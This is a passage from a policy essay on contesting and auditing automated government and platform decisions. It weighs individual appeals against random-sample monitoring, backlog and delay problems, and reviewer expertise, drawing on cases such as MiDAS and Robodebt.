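| Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws has just passed | Yes | No | No |
| California privacy regulations | Compliance date is 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the business offers no opt-out | No | No |
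| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force | Yes, on request | No, though software made the first decision | No |
| US federal guidance on agency AI | In force for federal agencies | Yes, where appropriate | No | No |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 version | Postponed before it took effect | Yes, where technically feasible | No | No |

Most of these rules are written as if the software were the danger. A Michigan official who applied MiDAS's rule by hand, recording fraud because a letter had gone unanswered, could have complied with nearly all of them.

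### The case for appeals and the case for measurement

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual right to contest AI decisions. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) cites them among advocates who expect such safeguards to make large systems accurate and fair.

The right matters for reasons besides accuracy. Someone who loses her income has a claim to be heard, even if the system is right 99% of the time. She may know facts that nobody else would have looked for, as Helen did. She can also start an appeal herself, without waiting for a regulator to act. These reasons apply to banks and insurers as well as to governments, because a refusal can do the same harm whoever sends it.

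Ho and colleagues put more faith in measurement. They start from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court set the test for what procedure the government owes someone. A court weighs the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. An agency that has never measured its error rate doesn't know that risk. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates the Constitution, though the leading cases have stopped short of requiring evaluation of a whole system.

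They doubt that appeals make a system much more accurate overall, and they see a similar weakness in lawsuits. The federal case over Michigan's software depended largely on the wording of the notices, so the judges had little reason to ask how the agency could have designed a better way to detect fraud.

Green would stop some systems before they made any decisions to appeal. An agency would first have to justify its algorithm in a written report. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be unacceptable however accurate the software was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much human judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could let a trustworthy algorithm run largely by itself where clear rules settle the matter, but it should not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that need a lot of discretion. If people and software were to decide together,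 the agency would have to show by experiment that people could oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improved their decisions. It could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the report.

Comparing someone's income with a limit takes little discretion, so Helen's program might well have passed unless someone had thought to test it on late wages. Robodebt would have had more trouble, because its departments would have had to publish evidence that averaging gave the right answers. But the departments would have written that report themselves. They at first withheld their lawyers' 2014 advice from the ombudsman, and they might have left it out of the report too. Approval in advance therefore works much better if someone outside the agency can check the evidence.

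Ho and colleagues are wary of requiring too much testing before launch. A chatbot may pass every laboratory test and still fail on the questions claimants ask, and if testing is too burdensome, agencies may keep a worse manual system. They describe a food assistance office in Missouri where the queue ran out the door and applicants waited more than two hours for a required interview. Understaffing made it nearly impossible for some people to complete their applications, and a court ordered monitoring of the agency's progress. Ho and colleagues would match the amount of testing to the risk, exempt small pilots with good fallback procedures, and concentrate on checking systems after launch. Green's reply to this kind of worry is that an agency can reject an algorithm and still make other changes.

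A small pilot is a sensible compromise, since a fault that harms 200 people is easier to put right than one that harms 100,000. But it protects people only if someone with the power to stop the system has to look at the results. Robodebt had pilots, and the departments expanded the scheme even though most people in the pilots had not made contact.

### What a random sample finds

Martin and colleagues describe a form of monitoring called "human alongside the loop". Agency staff regularly check a random sample of the system's outputs, whether or not anyone has complained. This also keeps staff in practice at deciding cases themselves.

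Suppose Helen's agency stops 20,000 benefits in a year, and its program has two faults. It sometimes attaches a stranger's pay record to a claimant. The people affected can see the mistake, and half of them appeal. The program also counts late wages in the wrong month. Most people affected by this fault think the letter is correct because they did receive the money, so only 2% appeal.

| Type of decision | Number | Appeals | Expected number in a random sample of 1,000 |
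|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: a stranger's pay record | 400 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong: late wages | 2,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct | 17,600 | 360 | 880 |

If the reviewers get every appeal right, they reverse 240 of 600, or 40%. Five out of six reversals concern mixed-up records, so a manager who studies the appeals will fix those first. The sample shows that about 12% of all decisions are wrong, give or take two percentage points, and that late wages cause five times as many errors as mixed-up records. The agency could also sample the benefits it continued to pay, where mistakes cost public money and nobody has a reason to appeal.

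A sample is much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault affects a share *f* of decisions, the chance that a sample of *n* decisions contains at least one example is roughly:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one decision in 200, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision. If it affects one in 5,000, the agency would need to check about 15,000 decisions, or three-quarters of the year's total. That fault would have harmed only four people, and an appeal by any of them could have exposed it. Appeals are therefore still valuable for unusual cases, however good the sampling is.

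The people who check the sample also need better evidence than the system had. If they only reread the agency's file on Helen, they will repeat the program's mistake, so they have to ask her or her employer when she earned the money. At two hours a case, 1,000 checks would take 2,000 hours, a little more than a year of full-time work for one person.

Wisconsin's workforce department skipped this step. During the pandemic, it used a tool to clear holds on unemployment claims. According to Ho and colleagues, the department estimated how often the tool would be wrong by comparing its predictions with decisions staff had already made. The expected error rates ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. This method treats every staff decision as correct, so a tool that copied the staff's mistakes would have scored well. The department then rejected a call for continued testing, apparently because it thought this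 meant retraining the model.

An evaluation can also become a formality. California makes state departments evaluate IT service contracts worth more than $500,000 after the work is finished. The form has yes-or-no boxes for whether the contractor was on time, stayed within budget and met the other requirements. A regulator could prevent some of this by drawing the sample itself and publishing the results.

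Reviewing even a good sample corrects only the cases in it. In the example, the review finds about 100 of the 2,000 people who lost benefits because of late wages. The other 1,900 get nothing unless the agency has a duty to search for them or an outsider can order it to.

### Volume and delay

The most common objection to separation is that there are too many decisions. Early in the pandemic, some state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times as many claims as usual. Ho and colleagues report that one state thought it needed at least three times its staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. Martin and colleagues add that the share of American claimants who were paid on time fell from 97% to below 60%. During those months, employees who were rechecking decisions could not work on claims still waiting for a first decision.

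Martin and colleagues use this to argue against a uniform right to opt out of AI or have a human review it. Agencies use software for everything from reading scanned forms to deciding claims. If people could refuse to let a program check whether they had left a form blank, the agency would have to run two systems, and everyone would wait longer. People don't experience most of an agency's internal steps as decisions and have no reason to contest them, so the objection is sound for minor steps like this one, but it is much weaker for a final refusal.

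The objection is also sound for platforms, which reject so many complaints that full outside review of each one would be unrealistic. A benefits tribunal faces a smaller problem, but even a slight overload builds up. If it can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 1,200, it will have 2,400 cases waiting after a year. Suppose 400 of each month's cases come from one fault in the agency's software. Once the agency fixes it, the tribunal receives 800 a month and can clear the backlog in another year. If the tribunal can report such faults and the agency has to act on them, they can reduce the volume that makes outside review seem impossible.

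Delay does most harm to the person waiting, but continuing to pay them until the appeal is decided would reduce that harm. In *Goldberg*, the US Supreme Court made New York keep paying welfare until after a hearing. Suppose 100 people appeal against losing £400 a month and wait 37 weeks. Paying them all while they wait costs about £340,000. If 65% win, the agency would have owed most of this money anyway, and only about £119,000 goes to people who lose. The agency may recover some of that, but trying to collect it from poor households would cause hardship. Continued payment would also encourage more people with weak cases to appeal.

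Temporarily reversing a decision during an appeal doesn't suit every dispute. An insurer can't undo an operation it approved provisionally, and a platform shouldn't have to reopen a scammer's account for two months. In these cases, a quick internal review with a firm deadline, like the two weeks in the Platform Work Directive, is worth having even if a more independent body can hear the case afterwards.

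### Expertise, and systems that reviewers can't understand

Moving appeals away from the deployer can waste its staff's knowledge. The loss is serious where staff understand the rules and records well, as Helen's clerk did. It matters less where a software vendor holds the knowledge, or where nobody in the agency can explain the system, as in Arkansas. An outside reviewer can also call the deployer's experts as witnesses without letting them decide the appeal.

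Outside bodies can build up expertise, but they need time and regular work. The GAO gradually improved its questions and sampling over about a decade of testing the IRS help line. A small state or a specialised tribunal will rarely have enough work to keep a data scientist busy. Several could share a technical team, which would cost less, but each might have to wait its turn.

The last objection is that no reviewer, inside or outside the operator, can check a system she doesn't understand. But in many appeals she doesn't need to understand it. She can disregard its output and decide from the payslips, the medical letters or the disputed post.

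An auditor doesn't always need to see the code either. With a working copy of the program, he could enter data for an invented worker whose wages came late, as Helen's did, and find the fault in an afternoon. But a deployer or its vendor may refuse to provide one unless the law requires it.

The objection is strongest for systems that predict something nobody can observe. If a program estimates that a patient needs 17 days in a nursing home and the insurer stops paying on the 18th, nobody will learn what would have happened with another week of care. An auditor can compare the program's estimates with what happened to earlier patients, but their stays may also have depended on what insurers would pay for. So the reviewer has to rely on doctors who have examined the patient.
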